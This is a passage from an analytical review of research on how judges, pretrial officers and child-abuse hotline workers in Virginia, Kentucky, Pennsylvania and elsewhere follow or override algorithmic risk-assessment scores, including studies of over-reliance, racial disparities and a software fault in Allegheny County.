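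One simple fix is to assume that people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same age, charge and criminal record. But as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, this ignores facts that judges see but nobody records. Suppose two men match on all three, and a judge jails only the one who threatened a witness in the corridor. Even if the released man stays out of trouble, the other man might not have.

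### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges get similar defendants. In this made-up example, each judge hears 1,000 cases:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 800 |
| Released, then missed court or had a new arrest | 120 | 200 |

The lenient judge released 200 more people and had 80 more cases of misconduct, so the misconduct rate among the extra people was about 40 per cent. Among the people the strict judge released, it was 20 per cent. A researcher who applied that 20 per cent to the people in jail would have badly underestimated their risk.

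This calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release nearly everyone the strict judge would. It provides no information about the 200 people even the lenient judge jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate several possibilities for people like them.

Differences in leniency also let researchers test an algorithm. They can start with the 800 people whom the lenient judge released and count the 200 with the highest scores as jailed. That leaves 600 people, as many as the strict judge released, and the records show which of them missed court or had a new arrest. If fewer than 120 did, selecting people by score worked better than the strict judge's decisions.

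Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges to estimate how much their model could reduce misconduct or jailing. They found that stricter judges took their extra detainees from every level of predicted risk, rather than jailing only the next-riskiest defendants. The model could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime, perhaps because it learned their usual habits without their day-to-day inconsistency.

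Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average misconduct risk of Black and white defendants, including those detained before trial. They concluded that about two thirds of the gap in release rates came from judges' decisions rather than from differences in risk.

Researchers can't tell from random assignment what a judge was trying to achieve. A judge may release someone out of mercy despite expecting trouble, and a researcher who treats every release as a prediction of good behaviour will count this as a mistake. This is less of a problem for the bail decisions that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, where judges were supposed to consider only risk, than for sentencing, where they also consider punishment and rehabilitation.

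### Virginia's recommendation for low-risk offenders

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission developed a risk assessment tool to identify them. The tool went into use statewide in July 2002. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

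A probation officer or prosecutor added up the points. If the total was below a cut-off, they ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet. Alternative punishment meant probation or, for someone facing more than a year in prison, possibly a shorter jail term. Judges could look up the exact score in the worksheets, but it came without an estimate of the person's probability of reoffending.

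Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it. The two groups were similar in age, race, recent convictions and recommended sentence, so the risk tool's recommendation probably explains any jump in sentences there. People just above the cut-off were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer.

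Judges were therefore paying attention to the tool, but they diverted only 44 per cent of the people it recommended. They also diverted 16 per cent of those it did not recommend. Even the 44 per cent overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have diverted some of these people anyway. Prosecutors had a large role too, since nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas. In many of these, the lawyers had probably agreed a sentence for the judge to approve.

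To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in sentences for eligible offenders with changes for offenders the tool didn't cover. They found no net change in how often eligible offenders went to jail or prison, or for how long. Judges seem to have treated an empty box as a reason to sentence more harshly. Suppose 400 of 1,000 offenders get a tick, and 24 of them avoid jail because of it. If 24 of the other 600 go to jail because their box is empty, the recommendation has changed 48 sentences, but the number of offenders jailed stays the same.

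A separate tool for sex offenders had the opposite effect from the one the commission intended. High scores raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, and low scores did not lower it. After the tool was introduced, sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores protected judges from political criticism for leniency, which fits the earlier account of blame.

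### No clear fall in reoffending

If the nonviolent tool moved jail places from low-risk to high-risk people, reoffending should have fallen. In Stevenson and Doleac's main analysis, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. Most of their other measures showed no significant change. A few suggested fewer new charges after five or seven years, but sentences also seemed longer in that part of the data, so more time behind bars could explain the drop.

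People just above the cut-off spent more time locked up than people just below it, and they were eight percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing and six points less likely within seven. This suggests that, near the cut-off, jail did not cancel out the benefit by making people more likely to offend afterwards, a possibility the researchers had considered.

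Weak predictions are more plausibly part of the explanation. Among people who avoided jail and prison, the tool's scores explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in reoffending. The scores still had some predictive value, since the reoffending rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth than in the least risky tenth. A random forest that Stevenson and Doleac built did about as well, so a more complicated formula would probably not have helped much.

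### Age, work and race in Virginia's overrides

Stevenson and Doleac's other explanation is that judges departed from the score for reasons unrelated to prediction. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the nine points for five or more incarcerations as an adult, but many judges regard youth as a reason for leniency. Among people with the same score and recommended sentence, those under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to be diverted than older offenders. Judges were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people.

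These overrides don't look like corrections of the tool's predictions. The researchers' own risk score, which used more of the criminal record, didn't help predict when judges would depart from the official score. But neither score included unrecorded facts such as remorse, so some judges may have had information about risk that the researchers couldn't see.

The tool led to harsher treatment of young people, but judges reduced this effect by not always following its recommendations. The chance of jail or prison for offenders under 23 rose by four percentage points relative to older offenders, compared with 15 points in a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published abstract that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

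According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation also suggested slightly more reoffending. That estimate is tentative because it assumes that jailed people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which selective labels make doubtful.

Stevenson and Doleac argue that if judges are reluctant to jail teenagers at bail hearings too, Kleinberg and colleagues may have counted some deliberate mercy as prediction error. The potential gains from following an algorithm would then be smaller than their simulation suggests. Kleinberg and colleagues did check whether sympathy for people with jobs or families could explain their results, and found that it could not. That finding may not hold for sympathy for the young, because age is one of the strongest predictors of crime.

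The evidence on race is mixed. Judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert high-scoring Black offenders than white offenders with the same score and recommended sentence. Statewide, the tool had no detectable effect on the racial gap in sentences, although a moderate increase remains possible. In the half of courts where the cut-off mattered most, sentences for Black offenders rose by about 17 per cent relative to those for white offenders.

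The tool's influence also faded. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. Judges diverted 45 to 50 per cent of low-risk offenders in the early years but only 35 to 40 per cent by 2017. This is the opposite of what one might expect from Parasuraman and Manzey's theory that people check a machine less as they get used to it. Perhaps the training wore off, or judges decided the tool wasn't helping them.

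### A more favourable study of Virginia

Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues at Tulane University studied over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia and reached a more favourable conclusion. According to the university's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the risk tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 per cent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. Jail terms for people with a recommendation fell by nearly a month on average. The university calls the tool AI, although Virginia's form is a points checklist.

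The Tulane figures measure how a recommendation affected the people who received one. Stevenson and Doleac also found that these people got shorter sentences, but their before-and-after comparison included everyone eligible for the tool, including people who got no recommendation and received harsher sentences. The tool could therefore have helped low-risk offenders without reducing the total number of people in jail.

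The studies disagree more seriously about reoffending. Tulane reports a rate of about 14 per cent when judges followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, and 25.71 per cent when they jailed the person instead. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But judges chose whom to jail, and they may have picked people with warning signs not included in the score. If so, those people would have reoffended more often whatever the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison of people on either side of the cut-off is less open to this objection, and it suggests incarceration reduced new charges, at least for people near the cut-off.

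Ho also found that the recommendations narrowed the gap between men's and women's sentences, but that judges declined them more often for Black offenders. Black offenders were 6 per cent less likely than similar white offenders to receive an alternative punishment, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac found no significant racial difference among people the tool recommended for diversion, though they did find one among those it didn't. The findings may differ because Ho's study had enough cases to detect a smaller difference, or because judges behaved differently in the years it covered.

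### A new recommendation in Kentucky

Virginia introduced the score and the recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which influenced judges. Kentucky introduced the score first. Pretrial officers there usually phone a judge within 24 hours of a person's arrival at jail, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. Before June 2011, judges could learn whether the state's tool rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk, and that month a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. A judge could override this recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

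Under the points table in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), the man with the stolen car gets seven points for his pending charge, two for his misdemeanor conviction and two for missing court. If the theft isn't one of the most serious classes of felony, his total is 11. That counts as moderate risk, so the law recommends release without money bail. If he also had no verified local address and no verified means of support, he would get three more points. He would then be high-risk, and the judge would receive no recommendation.

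The law called for release without money bail in the roughly 90 per cent of cases rated low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting it in only 32 per cent of cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 and found that, after the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk defendants, whose scores came with no recommendation. The Intercept (2020) gives a similar figure of 13 points for the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory.

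The recommendation may not explain all of this change. The formula stayed the same, but the law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already used the rating in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off. It also raised release without money bail by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though a "low-risk" rating would have given judges almost no new information about them.

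Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge could expect for a mistake. In the earlier example, a judge who expected nine times as much blame for a wrongful release as for a needless detention jailed anyone whose chance of rearrest was above 10 per cent. If the recommendation reduces that to four times as much blame, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, and the judge releases more people without changing any estimate of risk.

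Kentucky's records fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. Any of these motives could lead a judge to follow a recommendation without believing that the score behind it is accurate. Albright points to a similar result from American immigration detention, where Hausman found that release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations. The risk predictions changed at the same time, which may have contributed to the fall.

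Even after the law, Kentucky judges granted release without money bail to only about 46 per cent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, overriding more than half of the recommendations. The effect on who left jail seems to have been smaller still. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration rates, although the tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. One likely reason is that many people in Kentucky had already been leaving jail by paying bail.

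### Equal scores but unequal bail

Black defendants in Kentucky benefited less from the new recommendation than white defendants with the same score. In an earlier draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) attributes this mainly to differences between judges, since those who handled more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the law, also found that regional differences in judges' responses could widen racial gaps.

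A gap can arise this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. For example, one county might have 800 white and 200 Black defendants with moderate scores, and a judge who follows the recommendation against money bail in 60 per cent of cases. Another might have 200 white and 800 Black defendants with the same scores, and a judge who follows it in 30 per cent. Across both counties, 54 per cent of white defendants would avoid money bail, compared with 36 per cent of Black defendants.

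Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may feel that a recommendation gives them less political cover. Her 2025 abstract no longer mentions the racial result, so that result is best treated as provisional. If the result holds, the state would need to make adherence to recommendations more even across counties to close this kind of gap. Training individual judges to treat defendants equally wouldn't close it.

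### Which judges improve on the algorithm

High override rates would be good if judges were mostly correcting the tool's mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether they were, using bail decisions made in an American city between October 2016 and March 2020. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024) reports that judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain high-risk defendants.

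These judges were more lenient than their tool recommended, whereas Kentucky judges were stricter. Override rates may therefore depend on how far a recommendation is from what judges would have done without it. The 54 per cent figure also counts against the idea that judges always find it safest to follow a recommendation to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that neither could get a lower misconduct rate just by jailing more people. For example, if a judge released 700 of 1,000 defendants, the comparison group was the 700 with the lowest scores. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher among the people judges released than among those the algorithm would select. For 700 releases, that is about 17 more people who miss court or are arrested again.

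About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Most of the weaker judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The two groups had similar demographics, political leanings and experience, but the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. After they heard about a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate in unrelated cases fell by up to about 12 percentage points, while the stronger judges showed no such reaction.

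The groups also seemed to use different information. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts, including race, while the stronger ones focused on factors the algorithm left out, such as drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. The stronger judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult.

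This supports the idea that an override helps when it adds useful facts the tool lacks. But the study covered only 62 judges, so the profile of the stronger group depends on about six people. It would be risky to choose judges, or decide who may override a tool, on that basis. The result also depends on the tool. In Dane County, commissioners imposed needless cash bail less often than they would have by following the PSA's recommendations.

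### If judges followed recommendations more often

Judges in the same system can differ greatly in how often they follow a tool. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 report by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found that 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while another 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. A judge's age, previous job and area explained some of this variation, but half of it was not linked to anything the researchers could observe about the judge. When judges departed from the tool, they often did so because they gave more weight to criminal history or the seriousness of the charge.

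Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely followed them, but recidivism did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. This comparison avoids the selective labels problem because it counts every defendant assigned to a judge, including people in jail, though it requires that both groups of judges received similar defendants. Anwar and colleagues conclude that judges who rarely follow the tool could release more people without harming public safety.

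That reading is reasonable, but judges who already agree with a tool may differ from other judges in ways that matter, such as the conditions they attach to release. Pushing a reluctant judge to follow more recommendations might therefore not produce the same results.

The RAND team also found that racial disparities in detention shrank as adherence rose. This is compatible with the Kentucky result, since a gap caused by only some judges following a recommendation could close if they all did. It fits less well with the Virginia result, where the racial gap grew in the half of courts where the tool had most influence. Virginia's tool gave points for being unemployed and for being unmarried, and both contributed to Black offenders' higher scores. Whether following a tool more closely narrows or widens a racial gap can therefore depend on what the tool counts.

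### Combining the studies

Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. Risk assessment tools were associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of the outcome were lower with a tool. If a court jailed 50 per cent of people before it had a tool, a ratio of 0.63 would mean about 39 per cent afterwards. If 30 per cent reoffended before, a ratio of 0.85 would mean about 27 per cent afterwards.

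Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, though a fall from 50 to 39 per cent would make a big difference to a jail. The quality of the studies is a bigger problem. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half had a serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

A before-and-after comparison can easily go wrong when a law makes several changes at once. Kentucky's 2011 law, which was about 150 pages long, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. This changed who appeared before judges at the same time as the recommendation changed what judges did. Albright excluded the affected offences, but a study that didn't would have mixed the two effects. The large average effect in the meta-analysis therefore deserves less weight than the findings from Virginia and Dane County, where stronger designs found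 little or no overall benefit.

### Whether the records rule out over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite frequent overrides, the fading influence of Virginia's tool and the lack of a significant effect on errors in Dane County. They think this should calm fears of automation bias, but note that good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States, and that more research should follow judges over time.

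The records show that American judges don't follow recommendations automatically. In several of these studies, the more obvious problem is that judges ignored advice that would have improved their decisions. But overall override rates are almost useless for detecting over-reliance on wrong recommendations.

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases, and in 20 of them the file shows that the recommendation rests on a mistake, such as a dismissed charge that the score still counts. The judge overrides 300 of the other recommendations because of the seriousness of the charge, but misses all 20 mistakes. The judge's adherence rate is 70 per cent. If a colleague overrode the same 300 and also caught every mistake, the colleague's rate would be 68 per cent. Both judges look independent, and a reader could easily dismiss the difference of two percentage points as chance.

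Averages can also hide deference in routine cases. A judge might follow 95 per cent of recommendations in 800 minor cases and 30 per cent in 200 serious ones, for an overall rate of 82 per cent. The judge would then be unlikely to override a faulty score in a minor case, despite overriding the tool in 70 per cent of serious ones.

Deference can also vary over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail decisions by judges in competitive partisan elections. Judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. An average over several years would hide this temporary increase. Pretrial misconduct barely changed. Fear of blame explains the increase better than automation bias does, because the judges presumably did not come to trust the algorithm more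 for just a few weeks.

Records of judges' decisions miss some overrides. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes the personal, professional and organisational pressures that lead pretrial officers to override recommendations themselves. If a judge then agrees with the officer, a researcher who sees only the final recommendation may count the judge as having followed the tool. Scores can also be missing. In Virginia, about 30 per cent of offenders who seemed eligible for the nonviolent tool had no score. Some were not eligible, but staff also seem to have skipped the form, more often when the lawyers had already agreed a sentence.

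Evidence from real courts suggests that judges follow mistaken recommendations, but it concerns sentencing guidelines rather than risk scores. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), whose work Albright describes, studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Errors in either direction changed the sentences people received. If the judges could have found the mistakes by redoing the calculation, this is over-reliance in the strict sense. Judges may give more weight to a state's guidelines than to a risk score, so an equally mistaken score might change sentences less.

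## What judges and court staff say about using scores

Court records show how often judges override a recommendation but not why. Few studies have looked into the reasons, according to *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making* (Knes, Lowder and colleagues, 2025). Researchers who interview judges and court staff can learn what they know about a tool, what they say they do with it, and how they get around it, but can't establish that the reason a judge gives is the one that drove the decision. The 1975 bail study mentioned earlier found a wide gap between judges' stated and actual reasons.

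### A tool that Pennsylvania judges didn't read

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk assessment tool. The commission's fifth proposal was the *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, 2019). The commission approved a formula in September 2019 by seven votes to two (Associated Press, *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges*, 2019).

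For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) asked officials in five Pennsylvania counties how they used the tool. She counts 23 interviewees, though the groups she lists add up to 22: 15 criminal court judges, three probation officers, and four current or former commission staff. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it ever affecting a decision. Five called it "useless" or "worthless".

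The finding that judges ignored the risk tool is more reliable than one would expect from a sample of only 15 judges. Another 71 whom Pruss approached did not take part, but the judges who agreed to discuss the tool probably knew more about it than most, and some declined because they knew nothing about it. The commission's analysis also found no change in the decisions that the tool was supposed to influence.

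Part of the explanation is what the tool showed judges. It adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and sorts people into low, typical and high risk. Judges see only a small box on the sentencing form, not the points or the category. The box reads "Additional Information" if the person is low-risk or high-risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to get more background, usually by ordering a pre-sentence report. A judge who sees it can't tell from the form whether the defendant is low-risk or high-risk.

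An earlier version of the tool showed judges the score and how the defendant compared with other people. The commission removed both after receiving more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile. Opponents feared that the scores would spread racial bias, and one organiser who had campaigned against the tool considered the final version much less damaging. However, the changes also left judges with little reason to look at it.

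The judges also had settled habits about when to order a pre-sentence report. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. None wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained only what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep anyone there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

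An adherence rate would be meaningless here because a judge can follow or override every "Additional Information" recommendation without reading the form, by ordering a report in every case or in none.

Many judges also didn't know how the tool worked, or even that it existed. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* required the commission to run six months of training from January 2020, before courts began using the tool that July. Commission staff told Pruss that the pandemic had derailed their information campaign. Several judges asked her to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One didn't believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Another had an online training session running in the background while they talked.

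Pruss argues that these organizational problems explain the judges' behavior better than distrust of algorithms does. About half the judges worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and some raised concerns about racial bias or thought experienced judges could do better unaided. But a slight majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case. More than half wanted different information, such as how the tool calculated its result or which sentences reduce reoffending. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred a more detailed tool that the county already used.

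Pruss also treats distrust as secondary because judges tended to bring it up later in the interview. This is weaker evidence, since her interview guide left general views of risk tools until last. She argues for abolishing such tools, partly because they use up resources without changing sentences. Her interviews support that conclusion for the Pennsylvania tool, but they provide little evidence of how judges respond to a tool that does show them a score.

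### Why Virginia judges differ

Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders gave judges a clearer message, and most judges knew about the tool. Garrett and Monahan found that 42 per cent of the 3,396 people with a low-risk result in the 2016 fiscal year received an alternative punishment. This share ranged from 22 to 67 per cent across the state's 31 court circuits, and from 7 to 85 per cent across individual judges.

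Chance accounts for some of the variation between judges. The state had about 160 circuit judges, so each sentenced about 21 low-risk people on average, and chance alone could easily move a judge's rate by 20 percentage points in either direction. But a circuit had about 110 such cases on average, and chance would rarely move its rate by more than about 10 points. Most of the variation between circuits is therefore probably not due to chance.

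In late 2017, Garrett and Monahan sent an anonymous survey about the tool to all 161 circuit judges, and 85 replied. Eight in ten said that sentences for drug and property offenders should reflect the risk of reoffending as well as blame for the current crime. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and another third said they usually did. Some dismissed it, including one judge who wrote "I also don't go to psychics" and reported paying the worksheets very little attention.

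Five in six judges usually considered the result, yet fewer than half of low-risk offenders received an alternative. Judges can consider a recommendation and still reject it, and many had a practical reason to do so. Seven in ten rated the local alternatives, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate. One reported a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview. Three quarters said better provision would change how they sentenced.

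Garrett and Monahan checked this explanation against the records and found that judges imposed more sentences without jail in districts where more treatment was available. This is better evidence than the survey answers alone, though those districts may also have different offenders or more lenient judges. If the explanation is right, judges sometimes override a score even though they accept that the offender is low-risk, because they have no treatment program to send him to.

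The researchers couldn't match the anonymous survey answers to sentencing records, so they couldn't tell whether judges who said they always considered the tool followed it more often. Six in ten judges thought that judges would use alternatives more often if they had to give a written reason for rejecting one, but two thirds opposed such a rule, and several complained about the extra paperwork.

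### Deference and override in the same judge

A judge's use of scores can vary from one case to the next. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who handled bail hearings in four large urban US counties, or 44 per cent of the judges doing that work there. Esthappan also interviewed lawyers and pretrial officers, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the counties.

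Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and some judges received the file only as the case began. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown said that when he had time, he asked why a score was high and decided whether he agreed. He found scores most useful when he was in a hurry and couldn't check them. At those times he opened the file, went straight to the number and left the rest unread.

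Judge Brown knew that scores could be wrong, so he seems to have used them as a shortcut rather than out of blind faith in computers. If the man with the stolen car came before him on a quiet morning, he might look into the score and find the order dismissing the pending charge, but on a busy morning he would probably miss it. If other judges do the same, adherence rates should rise on days with more hearings. Researchers could test this with court schedules.

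Other judges relied on scores selectively for different reasons. Judge Williams doubted the accuracy of her county's tool, which used defendants' own answers, but found very high and very low scores helpful. Judge Miller advised following the tool when releasing someone without bail, but was more willing to depart from it in other cases. A judge who does this relies on the score mainly when it supports a decision already made, which resembles the selective adherence described earlier.

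Judge Garcia overrode both high and low scores. She rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. She also distrusted low scores for people caught with high-capacity gun magazines, because the tool did not account for weapons. Months later, Esthappan watched her use a standard script to handle six cases in half an hour. The seventh defendant had such a magazine and a low score. She interrupted his lawyer as he cited the score and ordered the defendant detained.

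In this case, at least, the judge's account matched what she did in court. That doesn't prove she weighed the score and found it unconvincing, because she might have detained anyone with that weapon, whatever the score.

Judges also used scores to defend decisions in public. Several feared that someone they released would hurt a person, and judges in one county said they did not want to end up in the next day's newspaper. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges usually began by saying that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When a score did not support a decision, they said they were making it "despite" the score and gave their own view of the case.

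Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions, but the examples are more mixed. Judge Hall described using a score to oppose a victim who wanted someone locked up, and Judge Garcia rejected the high score of the man with the crack because she thought it too harsh. Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure the effect on who was released.

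A larger survey also suggests that judges may follow a score without believing it. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?*, surveyed judges, lawyers and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions. Esthappan reports that 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, while 79 per cent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 per cent often decided in line with the tool without often agreeing with its scores. Some may have been deferring to the tool, and others may have reached the same decision for their own reasons.

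### Choices that shape the score

Pretrial staff use their own discretion before a judge sees a score. Riley interviewed 74 people, mostly pretrial staff but also 16 public defenders, and visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend bail hearings. The first 26 interviews covered 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument. Officers complete this tool partly by interviewing defendants in jail, and it is separate from the state's sentencing tools.

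One of its questions is whether the defendant has a job. An officer told Riley that 20 hours a week was enough, and that he didn't care whether the person paid tax on the income. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and didn't count odd jobs. If the man with the stolen car did casual work for 25 hours a week, his score would depend on which of them interviewed him.

The question about past drug abuse leaves even more room for judgement, because the manual doesn't limit how far back "the past" goes. One officer looked for firm evidence such as convictions, treatment or failed drug tests, while another relied on conversation. A judge can't easily spot these differences, because the report includes the officer's answer but not necessarily the standard the officer used.

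Some officers changed answers on purpose. One said that when a defendant was close to the line between recommendations for and against release, the officer would "go back and play with it" to see whether a different answer about work or drugs changed the result. It usually didn't, but when it did, the officer sometimes let the defendant benefit.

Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia's sentences by comparing people on either side of a cut-off. This method would be a problem for a study of the state's bail decisions if staff move people they favor across the cut-off, because the two groups would then differ in ways that the records don't show.

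Other defendants had no score because they were never interviewed. Officers in one place suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had refused interviews, to avoid having to arrange them. A public defender said courts could then hold the supposed refusal against the defendant.

A tool that doesn't use an interview avoids only some of these problems. For example, the PSA counts earlier violent convictions, so someone has to decide which local offences are violent. A pretrial manager in a rural county told Riley that counties in her state interpreted the same factors differently. Kentucky reduces this variation by calculating PSA scores in state-run call centres. But officers there also write reports on defendants' finances, history and past conduct, and these reports can lead a judge to depart from the recommendation.

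In Virginia, officers may formally override the tool's recommendation if they give the court a written reason, but state guidelines limit this to 15 per cent of cases. They can get around the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances without recording an override, so the official rate understates how often they try to change the outcome. Some officers defined safety differently from the tool's designers. One opposed release for homeless heroin users because she feared they would die, a danger that a forecast of rearrest or missed court dates doesn't cover.

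Others were protecting themselves from blame. After prosecutors made staff feel personally responsible for recommendations, one agency printed a disclaimer on its reports saying that the recommendations were automatic and did not reflect anyone's professional opinion. Another officer recommended against release in rape cases whatever the tool advised, and wanted any override to come from the judge, so that a new crime couldn't "come back on pretrial". A judge and the officer making the recommendation may therefore each be hoping to share the blame with the other.

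## Audits of tools in daily use in Pennsylvania, the Netherlands and Spain

How officials respond to wrong scores is a better test of over-reliance than how often they follow scores overall. Researchers could not ethically give officials wrong scores in real cases, but software faults did so in Pennsylvania and the Netherlands. The evidence from Spain is less direct, consisting mainly of override rates and killings that followed low scores.

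### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

Call workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates it from county records on the people involved, including earlier welfare cases, criminal history and use of mental health services. For each child, the tool predicts whether the county will remove the child from home and whether someone will report the family again. The worker sees the highest score for any child. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the case gets the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

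After the launch, a fault made some live database queries return zeros, so the tool could score a family with earlier welfare cases as if it had none. The county disclosed the fault, and Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used it as a test in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated the score each worker should have seen and compared it with the one on the screen. The two scores were usually equal or close, but sometimes far apart. The researchers excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017.

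The workers did take the tool into account. They sent about 45 per cent of calls for investigation both before and after the launch, but they chose different ones. Of the calls whose correct score would have given them the mandatory label, they sent 58 per cent for investigation before the launch and 71 per cent afterwards.

Nor did they follow it blindly. If they had, two calls with the same score on the screen would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever the correct score was. The results for calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15 were very different:

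| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Sent for investigation | County opened a case after investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| All other calls | About 30% | 15% |

The last column matters because it doesn't depend on the tool being right. Social workers who visited the families also found more reason to act where the displayed score had been too low.

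Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls with the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those that had it by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted exaggerated scores below the top band. Fear of blame could explain this, as it may explain why some judges release fewer people than they should. It is hard to say how many of the 57 per cent were cases of over-reliance, because many of these families' correct scores were probably just under 18, and workers might have investigated them without the label.

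Workers who relied only on the records would also produce this pattern, but the change after the launch counts against that explanation. However, among calls that deserved the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The label can't have caused the rise from 58 to 71 per cent in calls where it never appeared. The tool may have led workers to read the records more carefully in general, or something else at the county may have changed, although the researchers knew of no new policy or change in the kinds of call.

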